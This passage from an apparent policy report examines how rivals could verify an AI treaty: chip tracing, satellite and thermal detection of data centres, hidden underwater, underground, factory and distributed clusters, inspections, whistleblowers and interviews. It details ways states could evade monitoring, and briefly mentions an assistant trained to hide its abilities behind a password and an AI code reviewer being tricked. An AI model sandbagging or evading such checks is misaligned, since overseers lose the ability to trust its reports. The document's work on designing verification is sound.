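Each country could also embed its own evaluators and let the other side check their work. If the evaluators at Tarn produced 200 findings a year, the rival could choose 20 at random and have the sealed room or a joint team reproduce them. If the evaluators had falsified a tenth of their findings, the rival would have a nearly 90% chance of picking at least one false finding. Tarn's government could not predict the selection, so the check would be useful even if the evaluators answered to that government. The check would work well for a finding such as "the filter signed every request this week", but badly for a judgement about whether managers take warnings seriously.

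Evaluators are also targets for spies. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A team with deep access to several frontier companies would be a more valuable target, which is a reason to keep its work computers and notes inside each company's building.

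## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Embedded evaluators and network taps work only in buildings that Tarn has declared. To confirm claim 2.B, that no large undeclared clusters exist, the rival can trace AI chips from the few factories that make them to where each one ended up, or it can search for the buildings that house them. Tracing works best for new chips, so the rival still has to search for any whose location became unknown before the agreement.

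### Following chips out of the factory

Very few companies can make frontier AI chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. After testing, the processors go to packaging, which joins each one to stacks of very fast memory. TSMC dominates this kind of packaging too, and almost all the memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Other companies then build the finished chips into servers for data centre operators.

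Inspectors at each stage could compare what arrives with what leaves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every chip needs six stacks of memory. A packaging plant reports 40,000 finished chips, but the memory makers say they delivered 252,000 stacks, enough for 42,000 chips. Unless the plant can show inspectors 12,000 spare or broken stacks, 2,000 chips are missing. To hide them, a cheat would have to falsify records at several companies in different countries.

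Koopmanschap and Barten would track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, forbid most transfers elsewhere, and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. They expect this to be technically sufficient today, because a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret. Stealing a few hundred chips in transit is easier than stealing 100,000, but tracking does not stop working at any particular cluster size.

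The political problems may be harder to solve than the engineering ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles aside. Chinese inspectors would need access to plants in Taiwan and South Korea, and American inspectors would need access to Huawei's suppliers.

Tracking also has to continue after installation, because chips break. A state with a million chips could gain 10,000 untracked chips a year by falsely reporting 1% of them as scrapped. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips and watch somebody destroy them.

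### Where the records run out

Companies sold millions of AI chips before anybody was tracking them for a treaty. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research group Epoch AI tries to work out who owns them, using chip makers' financial disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Using these data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million (78%) to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch treats as one group, and 3.4 million went to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

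Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since the missing chips probably belong to many ordinary businesses.

Knowing who owns a chip also does not show inspectors where it is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the ownership data do not record which country chips are in, and that they list rented chips under the cloud company rather than the laboratory using them. The figures count a chip once its maker has delivered it to an immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and it can take weeks or months more for the chip to be running in a data centre. A treaty could fill many of these gaps by requiring companies to disclose their records. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle)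 owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their records would cover most of it.

Epoch has located a smaller share of the world's chips than it has traced to owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 large American sites. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received, a share Epoch gives as about 15%. This is a share of computing capacity, though Koopmanschap and Barten present it as a share of chips. Coverage has since tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and its *Methodology* put it at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

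Most of the other 54% is probably not being hidden. Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it says that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together have significant computing power. But a treaty partner could not assume that a site was missing from the list for an innocent reason.

Smuggling makes sales records wrong as well as incomplete. If a trading company in a third country buys 5,000 chips and secretly sends them to Tarn, the sales record still lists the trading company as the buyer. Epoch keeps a separate estimate of Nvidia chips that reached China in violation of American export controls. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that enforcing those controls requires something like the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, which would require sellers to find out who is really buying.

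China's own production is partly outside the supply chain that runs through Taiwan and South Korea. Huawei designs AI chips, and its output depends on how much fast memory it can get. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's, which could still be enough for a large hidden cluster. Customers had received 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, and 1% of that would be 150,000, or 1.5 times as many as in Tarn's declared data centre.

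### The heat that gives a large site away

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual in satellite images.

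Epoch's analysts also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate a site's capacity from the number and size of its cooling fans. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Epoch thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

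Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample was small, and even a program that found 20 large sites out of 20 could easily have a true miss rate as high as 14%. False alarms matter too, because a program that checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give analysts 1,000 buildings to investigate that weren't data centres.

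Searches of this kind usually start with a tip. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had a group of data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts found them by searching the right county for buildings resembling a known Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

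Images are more useful for checking what a developer has declared. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that it had finished the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Photographs from that month showed that builders had not yet laid all the foundations, and the steelwork did not seem close to completion until August.

Thermal cameras can add evidence that a site is running. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, in which the cooling systems and substations stood out by their heat. Heat can show that a building is busy, but verifiers would still need a visit or documents to establish that the machines inside were AI chips.

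### From 100,000 chips to 100

Smaller sites leave less evidence. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, including their rough figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Its data centre counts come from an estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | What has a similar power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many large cooling units, generators and a substation | Large smelters and cryptocurrency mines |
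| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, as well as paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, as well as hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

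Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops do not. But the rival would need Tarn's electricity companies to cooperate, and Tarn could avoid their meters by generating its own power. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but Tarn can close its airspace to them. Monitoring a site's internet traffic reveals little about training inside it.

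The power column also depends on which chips a site uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia where Huawei's chips provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents and the equipment uses 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI, equipment with a capacity of 946 megawatts provides 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts each. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore draw about 21 megawatts with Huawei's chips but only 8.5 with the ones in Memphis, which is below the size at which Clymer's program worked reliably. Export controls that keep efficient chips out of China may make hidden Chinese sites a little easier to find. As chips everywhere improve, the same amount of computing will give off less heat.

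All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tries to conceal them, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A hidden site may not need an unusual disguise. According to Epoch, Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips, although Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

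The evidence behind both ends of this range is thin. The claim that undisguised sites become hard to find below 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be much better at finding them. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to their six main layers of verification, because they consider this evidence less robust.

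### How long a hidden site would need

The size of a hidden site matters because it determines how soon the site could finish a forbidden training run. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same calculation for other sizes gives the following times.

| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
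|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

Whether an undetected site is a serious problem depends on the agreement's compute limit. If the agreement bans runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to break it, which would give inspectors plenty of time to find the site. Under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the same site could break the agreement in three days. A site with 1,000 H100s, which looks like a hotel from above, would need a month.

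These times may be too long because they are based on the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would then reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks.

Construction takes longer than most of these training runs. The Federation of American Scientists says a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from planning to opening. The rival's best chance of discovering one may therefore come before anyone switches on a chip, when it could notice cranes, new power lines and deliveries of cooling equipment. A state that put its chips in an existing building would avoid much of this visible activity.

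A hidden site could also run an existing model instead of training one. With the weights of Tarn's assistant, 10,000 H100s could run about 310 copies of it from the first day.

### Under water, underground and inside a factory

The seabed looks like a good place to hide a data centre, because the water conceals it and provides cooling. The Chinese company Highlander already runs commercial data centres in steel capsules on the seabed off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly carry out a frontier training run underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts and might consist of 75 to 100 capsules spread over 2 to 9 hectares. Existing undersea cables can deliver that much power, and cooling would be easy.

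Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Many repairs require a technician to unplug a part or clean a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. In Microsoft's two-year underwater trial, fewer than 1% of the servers failed, but the sealed atmosphere that protected them does not prevent faults in the optical connections that a training cluster depends on. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could work around these failures with a great many spare chips and connections, if it accepted high costs and long delays.

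Once the capsules were working, they would be hard to find. Suppose 200 megawatts of heat enters a current that is 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep and moves at 0.17 metres a second. A cubic metre of seawater takes about 4 million joules to warm by one degree, so the temperature rises by

200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3 °C.

Sea temperatures naturally vary by at least that much, and most coastal currents are faster. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but they would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, which is usually inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency, so a drone with sonar would have to confirm any detection.

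The construction work would be much easier to see. Teague and colleagues estimate that about 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables and that perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a cluster needs. Analysts can follow these ships by satellite and watch the few shipyards able to build the capsules. Repair visits would give them further chances to detect the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding a data centre under water is possible but much harder than hiding one on land.

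An old mine would be more practical, because technicians could walk in. The builders could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering and generate their own electricity, but they would still have to get rid of the heat. Carrying away 100 megawatts with river water that warms by 5 °C takes almost 5 cubic metres of water a second, which could leave a warm plume that a thermal camera could detect. At 10 megawatts it takes about half a cubic metre a second, which a modest river could hide. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from underground pumps and fans, but the rival would have to place them nearby, so it would first need a reason to suspect that particular mine. The operators could also mount the machines on dampers to reduce the vibrations.

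The most worrying place to hide a data centre on land is probably an ordinary factory. A smelter or chemical plant already has heavy power lines, cooling equipment, security fences and regular lorry traffic. If a plant uses 500 megawatts, a cluster of 10,000 H100s in one of its halls would add only 2% to its electricity use. Teague and colleagues consider a disguised industrial building an easier hiding place than the sea or a mine. Satellite images can help mainly if they catch the conversion work. After that, a rival would probably need chip records or an insider to find the cluster.

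### Many small sites instead of one

Tarn could also avoid having a large site. In distributed training, many small groups of chips each work on a different part of the training data and exchange updates over the internet. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed would require states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and would forbid linking smaller clusters to train a model together. But each small cluster would look legal by itself, and its owner could deny any connection to the others.

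MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks, based on published experiments with distributed training. The simulation led MIRI to add a memory limit, so a cluster must now be registered if it has either more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Memory matters because each site has to store the model, or its share of it, during training. With fewer chips allowed at each site, an evader would need five times as many sites, and the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model would nearly double. MIRI expects such a run to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians.

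A network that large would be very hard to keep secret. Suppose each site has a one in a thousand chance of being discovered during the run, independently of the others. The rival would almost certainly discover at least one of 10,000 sites, but would have only about a 1% chance of discovering any if there were ten.

Ten sites might be enough to break a strict agreement that limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed perform about 10²³ FLOP in six months, so ten such sites would reach the limit. Slow connections between the sites would lengthen the run, but a small company could still carry it out without a state's resources. Distributed training is therefore a fairly good way to hide a run just above a very low threshold, though a poor way to hide a new frontier model.

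### Demanding to see a particular building

Satellites and sales records can only point to suspicious places, so inspectors eventually have to look inside. Challenge inspections give each party the right to visit the other's undeclared sites at short notice. In MIRI's plan, the United States and China could each choose a site on suspicion or at random. If inspectors found one part of a distributed network, its equipment and connections might lead them to the rest, though the operators could disguise the traffic.

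The value of a visit depends on how far other evidence has narrowed the search. Suppose 400 buildings in Tarn's country have a steady 10-megawatt supply that the rival cannot explain, one of them houses a secret cluster, and the rival is allowed ten visits a year. If it chooses buildings at random, it has a 2.5% chance of finding the cluster that year. If thermal images and electricity records reduce the list to 40, the chance rises to 25%. If an insider's tip reduced the list to 12, the chance would be 83%.

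The notice period for inspections has to be short, because chips are easier to move than missile silos. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and a few dozen lorries could take them away in a day or two. The cooling plant and the 10-megawatt power line would be much harder to remove, and satellites could monitor the roads between the announcement and the visit. Inspectors who found an empty hall with that much power and cooling would have good reason to ask more questions.

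Tarn might refuse a visit because the building does contain a military secret. The inspectors could then offer to measure only the electricity going in and the heat coming out. If the building uses 200 kilowatts, it cannot be running 10,000 H100s, provided that inspectors can check for a hidden generator. The parties could also agree in advance on how to treat a refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and make the refusal itself a breach.

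A right to inspect is of little use if governments are afraid to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but none did for more than a quarter of a century. Such a demand is a public accusation that embarrasses the accuser if the inspectors find nothing, and it can expose an intelligence source. Random visits involve no accusation, and if most of the ten visits each year were random, the rival could include the one or two sites it suspected without revealing which they were.

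## What insiders and intelligence agencies could reveal

Hiding a cluster takes builders, technicians and engineers, and any of them could tell the other side about it. Faking a test or switching off a filter also takes people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in the papers on three large models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out builders and suppliers.

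The rival can learn what such people know in three ways. Whistleblowers can come forward, and staff may unintentionally reveal something in interviews. National intelligence agencies can recruit spies, intercept messages or break into computers, all without Tarn's consent.

People can expose cheating that hashes and sealed tests miss. For example, engineers who trained an assistant to hide its abilities behind a password would know they had done so. The table gives examples for each source.

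| Source | False test reports | Missing mitigations | Secret systems | Likely response of a determined state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | An engineer reports the password | An operator reports that a ministry skips the filter | A builder or supplier reports the site | Involve few people, vet them and watch them |
| Interviews | Staff disagree about how they ran the test | Staff can't describe the filter they supposedly maintain | Researchers can't account for months of work | Coach the staff, or keep the key people away |
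| National intelligence | An intercepted message discusses the faked score | A spy sees the unfiltered service in use | Hiring or chip rentals fit no declared project | Isolate its networks and plant false evidence |

Intelligence agencies already operate, and Scher and Thiergart rated whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in under a year, unlike most of the technical methods they surveyed. If governments wanted an agreement soon, they would have to rely heavily on information from people at first.

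### The chance that somebody talks

If 200 people know about a violation at Tarn, and each independently has a 1% chance a year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With only 20 people, the chance is about 18%.

A year may be too long to wait for a report. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s needs about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 200 people have only a 15% chance of producing a report in that time. The chance is higher if many of them already knew about the site during the months of construction.

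The 1% figure is invented, and the little evidence available suggests the real rate is lower. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) applied a similar formula to three exposed scandals: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee syphilis study and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The estimated chance of a leak was between 0.0004% and 0.0245% per person per year. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 200 people would make a report in a given year is between 0.08% and 4.8%.

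Grimes meant these rates as lower bounds and counted everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 NSA staff. If only 300 of them had known about PRISM, the rate would be a hundred times higher, and 200 people would have about an 8% chance of a leak. However, the rates may be too high because all three secrets came out, and the sample excludes secrets that people kept. Rewards and safe channels might raise the rate, but nobody knows by how much.

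The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but a state can make them all decide the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that Tarn's security service has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 87% to 49%, and adding more insiders could never raise it above 50%.

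A government would also choose people for their loyalty. If it used twenty engineers, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of any report that year would be only about 2%. Or it could divide the work so that technicians see only busy server racks and programmers believe they are building a weather model. If only ten of the 200 understand the whole project, the chance of a report is about 10%.

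Some staff may break a rule without knowing it. An engineer who leaves the worked examples out of a test prompt may not know that the treaty requires them. Training staff can help, but it doesn't address automation, which reduces the number of people who know about the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheat could remove that training, but whoever removed it would be another human witness.

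Evading technical checks also creates witnesses who could report it. Someone with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Few people have the skills to defeat a chip's security. One academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so inspectors might be able to offer most of them a way to report.

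### A channel across a border

Baker and colleagues describe what a formal programme would need if the employee's own government might try to suppress the report. Encrypted messages don't protect someone who has a camera over their desk or a bugged computer. Tarn would therefore have to send relevant employees on regular visits to a nearby office that the rival had secured. All visits would last the same amount of time, so Tarn couldn't tell from the length who had reported something.

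Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so the visits would have to focus on those most likely to know something. Tarn could leave out the best-informed people or send impostors. To detect impostors, inspectors could look up a visitor's publications and ask questions that only someone in that job could answer. An impostor could also use the visit to report the deception.

Employees also need to know what Tarn has declared. An engineer may know that a job used 20,000 chips without knowing that Tarn reported 10,000. In the secured office, the engineer could read the relevant part of the declaration on a computer while representatives of both sides watched without seeing the screen. The engineer could then tell the inspectors whether the declaration was true.

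Tarn will accept this only if the visits don't become a way to steal its secrets. The parties would list in advance what employees may report, and would exclude copies of weights, data and code. They would also agree on the inspectors' questions. If an inspector tried to get trade secrets, the employee could tell Tarn.

An informant may lose a career, or much more, so a whistleblower programme has to offer something in return. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty violation may produce no fine, so the parties would need a fund to pay informants. Scher also proposes asylum for informants and their families, though this helps only those who can get out of the country.

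Paying for reports also gives people a reason to invent violations. Baker and colleagues would pay only when inspectors can confirm a report independently. Honest mistakes would still take up inspectors' time. If one in 500 of Tarn's 5,000 employees mistakenly reported a violation each year, inspectors would have ten false leads to follow. The rival might even recruit an employee to make a false report as a pretext for a more intrusive inspection, so requiring a second source before any drastic step would be wise.

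### What the law protects so far

Telling a foreign government about a secret state project normally counts as espionage, so both parties would have to change their laws before insiders could legally do so. Existing whistleblower laws are meant to protect people who report to their own authorities or employers.

Even that protection is recent and patchy. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and the law offered little help (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The table combines that paper's account of the federal proposals with the comparison of state laws in the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

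| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, together with the state's general labour law | Employees; only those responsible for critical safety incidents if no law was broken | Violations of law; risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; significant danger, even to one person |
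| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Senate bill, May 2025) | AI employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
| Amendment to the annual defence bill (June 2026) | AI employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the Senate bill |

The two federal texts were still proposals in August 2026, as was the Great American AI Act, a broader draft with its own whistleblower rules. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal standard because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal and may not reach California's threshold. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's exclusion of contractors matters because frontier companies often use them to test models and attack safeguards.

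SB 53 gives dismissed employees some help in court. If an employee shows that their whistleblowing contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, and the official channels outside the company don't have to guarantee anonymity. The law also doesn't protect whistleblowers' relatives, whereas the EU's whistleblower directive does.

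For a treaty, the larger problem is who may receive a report. California's SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to foreign or international inspectors. It also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The law is therefore weakest for someone working on a secret government system, which is the case a rival would most want to hear about.

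### Interviews and lie detectors

Interviews could help reveal cheating even if no employee is brave enough to report it. Inspectors could separately ask ten members of Tarn's filter team what they worked on in June, then compare their answers with each other and with the company's records. Ten people can rehearse a story, but they will find it harder to agree on details they didn't expect to be asked about. A contradiction would be a reason to investigate further but wouldn't prove cheating, because honest people also misremember.

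The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a similar right for on-site inspectors at laboratories and data centres to question employees about their work.

Deciding who should attend an interview is difficult. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee it to prevent misconduct, but a researcher with something to report is unlikely to say it in front of an official from home. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing the employee's safety. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries as interviewers, which might ease fears of spying.

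There is no reliable lie detector, though one would make coaching interviewees much less useful. The CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, which record bodily signs of stress. But Scher, citing a 2003 report by the US National Research Council, notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. When few interviewees are lying, even a fairly good device would mostly flag truthful people. If ten of 1,000 interviewees were lying, a device that flagged 80% of liars and 10% of truthful people would flag eight liars and 99 truthful people.

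Scher thinks that even a weak signal could usefully prompt further investigation, and suggests sponsoring research into better methods. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing them because of the potential for abuse. Their caution seems right even if verification is the only concern. If inspectors could use a working lie detector to ask Tarn's engineers whether they had faked a test, Tarn's security service could use one to ask the same engineers whether they had talked to the inspectors, so the device would deter whistleblowers as well as cheats.

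### Research that fits in one server

People matter even more if an agreement restricts research, which it may have to do to keep better algorithms from undermining its compute threshold. Scher's paper, presented at a workshop in 2026, lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify such restrictions but does not specify which research to ban.

Research leaves much less physical trace than a large training run. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with the capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s fit in one server, draw about as much power as a few kitchen ovens, and can perform 10²¹ FLOP in under four days at 40% of full speed. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

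Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team trying to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips. Inspectors could therefore review the code of every training run on monitored clusters and look for methods unknown before the agreement. A secret team could still discover a better algorithm, but it couldn't run that algorithm on the largest clusters without showing it to the inspectors.

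There are also few enough relevant researchers to interview each year. Scher estimates thousands or tens of thousands, and interviewing 20,000 people for an hour each year would take about a dozen full-time interviewers. A ban would discourage many researchers from continuing. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

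These estimates assume that people do the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project will need chips and a capable model but hardly any staff, so there may be nobody to interview. For declared laboratories, Scher favours automated checks, such as an AI reviewer that reads all the code and reports only possible breaches. Inspectors would then have to check that the reviewer saw everything and that nobody had tricked it.

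Other items on the list would need strict limits because governments could use undercover sting operations or monitoring software on researchers' computers to suppress legitimate science or political opponents. Scher thinks whistleblower channels are much less open to such abuse and expects them and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects.

### Evidence that a government cannot show

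Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to use national technical means, such as satellites, and forbade interference with them. A similar clause would be harder to write for AI because much of the evidence is inside computers. Scher and Thiergart mention that a state could steal a rival's model to evaluate it. No government would sign a treaty that permitted this, since the sealed rooms and one-way links exist to prevent such theft.

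Agencies can also look for a secret model's effects. If a country's economy or armed forces suddenly did things its declared models couldn't support, that would be a sign of a stronger, undeclared model. Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect this way.

Evidence from spying is also hard to share. Suppose the rival intercepts a call in which two of Tarn's managers discuss a faked test score. If the rival plays the recording to other governments, Tarn will learn that the line is tapped and stop using it. If it keeps the recording secret, the other governments have only its word, and they know that intelligence agencies have been wrong before.

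The rival can instead use the call to decide where to look. It could ask inspectors to repeat that test in the sealed room and show everyone the result, while also making random requests as cover, as in challenge inspections. This works for a test that inspectors can repeat, but not for a conversation about what Tarn intends to do next year.

States with weak intelligence services would have to rely on stronger ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might trust the United States and China to catch each other cheating, because each has an interest in doing so. But either might keep quiet about a violation to protect a source, or exaggerate one to embarrass the other. An international agency with its own spies would be more neutral, but states would be unlikely to welcome a new organisation with permission to spy on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned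 of violations from national intelligence agencies.

Much of this evidence will be ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues set out increasingly forceful responses. The rival could first ask for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts, and could do so without revealing what prompted the request. It could then step up checks on one site, ask for more people to be allowed to read Tarn's declarations, or, in an extreme case, demand that Tarn switch off its clusters during the investigation. Shutting down 100,000 H100-equivalents would be so costly that Tarn would want to see the evidence first.

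## What it would take to rule out hidden frontier systems

Suppose the rival has traced chips, studied satellite images, interviewed engineers and visited ten buildings, and has found no secret cluster in Tarn's country. Nobody can search everywhere, so whether this evidence is enough for the rival to stay in the treaty depends on how sure it needs to be and what kind of hidden project would hurt it.

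### How sure is sure enough

The rival could insist on certainty that Tarn has hidden nothing, but no search can provide it, because any search could miss a server. It could instead ask for a high chance of finding any violation, however small. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that would require reliably finding ten scattered clusters of 16 chips each, which is nearly impossible. Or it could settle for a high chance of finding any significant violation early enough to respond.

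American governments adopted this last standard during the Cold War, although they argued for years over what to call it. In the 1970s they required "adequate" verification of the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in 1979 that this meant detecting any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond sufficiently. According to Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with the more stringent "effective", which emphasized on-site inspection. The definition hardly changed, and the disagreement was mostly about how much evidence was needed to meet it. CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* describes effective verification as the ability to detect militarily significant violations "in time to respond as necessary".

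According to a book from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, total certainty is unobtainable, and the question is what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. Some flagrant violations have little military significance. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk. The radar clearly violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as Moscow admitted in 1989, but it could have done little to help shoot down American missiles. Small violations can still add up or show that a state is testing the limits, and in 1992 the State Department said that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

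For AI, the parties would have to put numbers on both "matters" and "in time". Suppose the rival considers a hidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP dangerous and would need 120 days to respond, for instance by restarting work it had paused. A secret site with 100,000 H100s would take about 289 days to complete the run, so the rival would have to find it within the first 169 days. If its searches had a 10% chance of finding the site each month, the chance of finding it in time would be only about 44%. Raising that to 80% would require a 25% chance each month. If the rival needed only 30 days to respond, a 10% monthly chance would be enough to find the site in time in 59% of cases.

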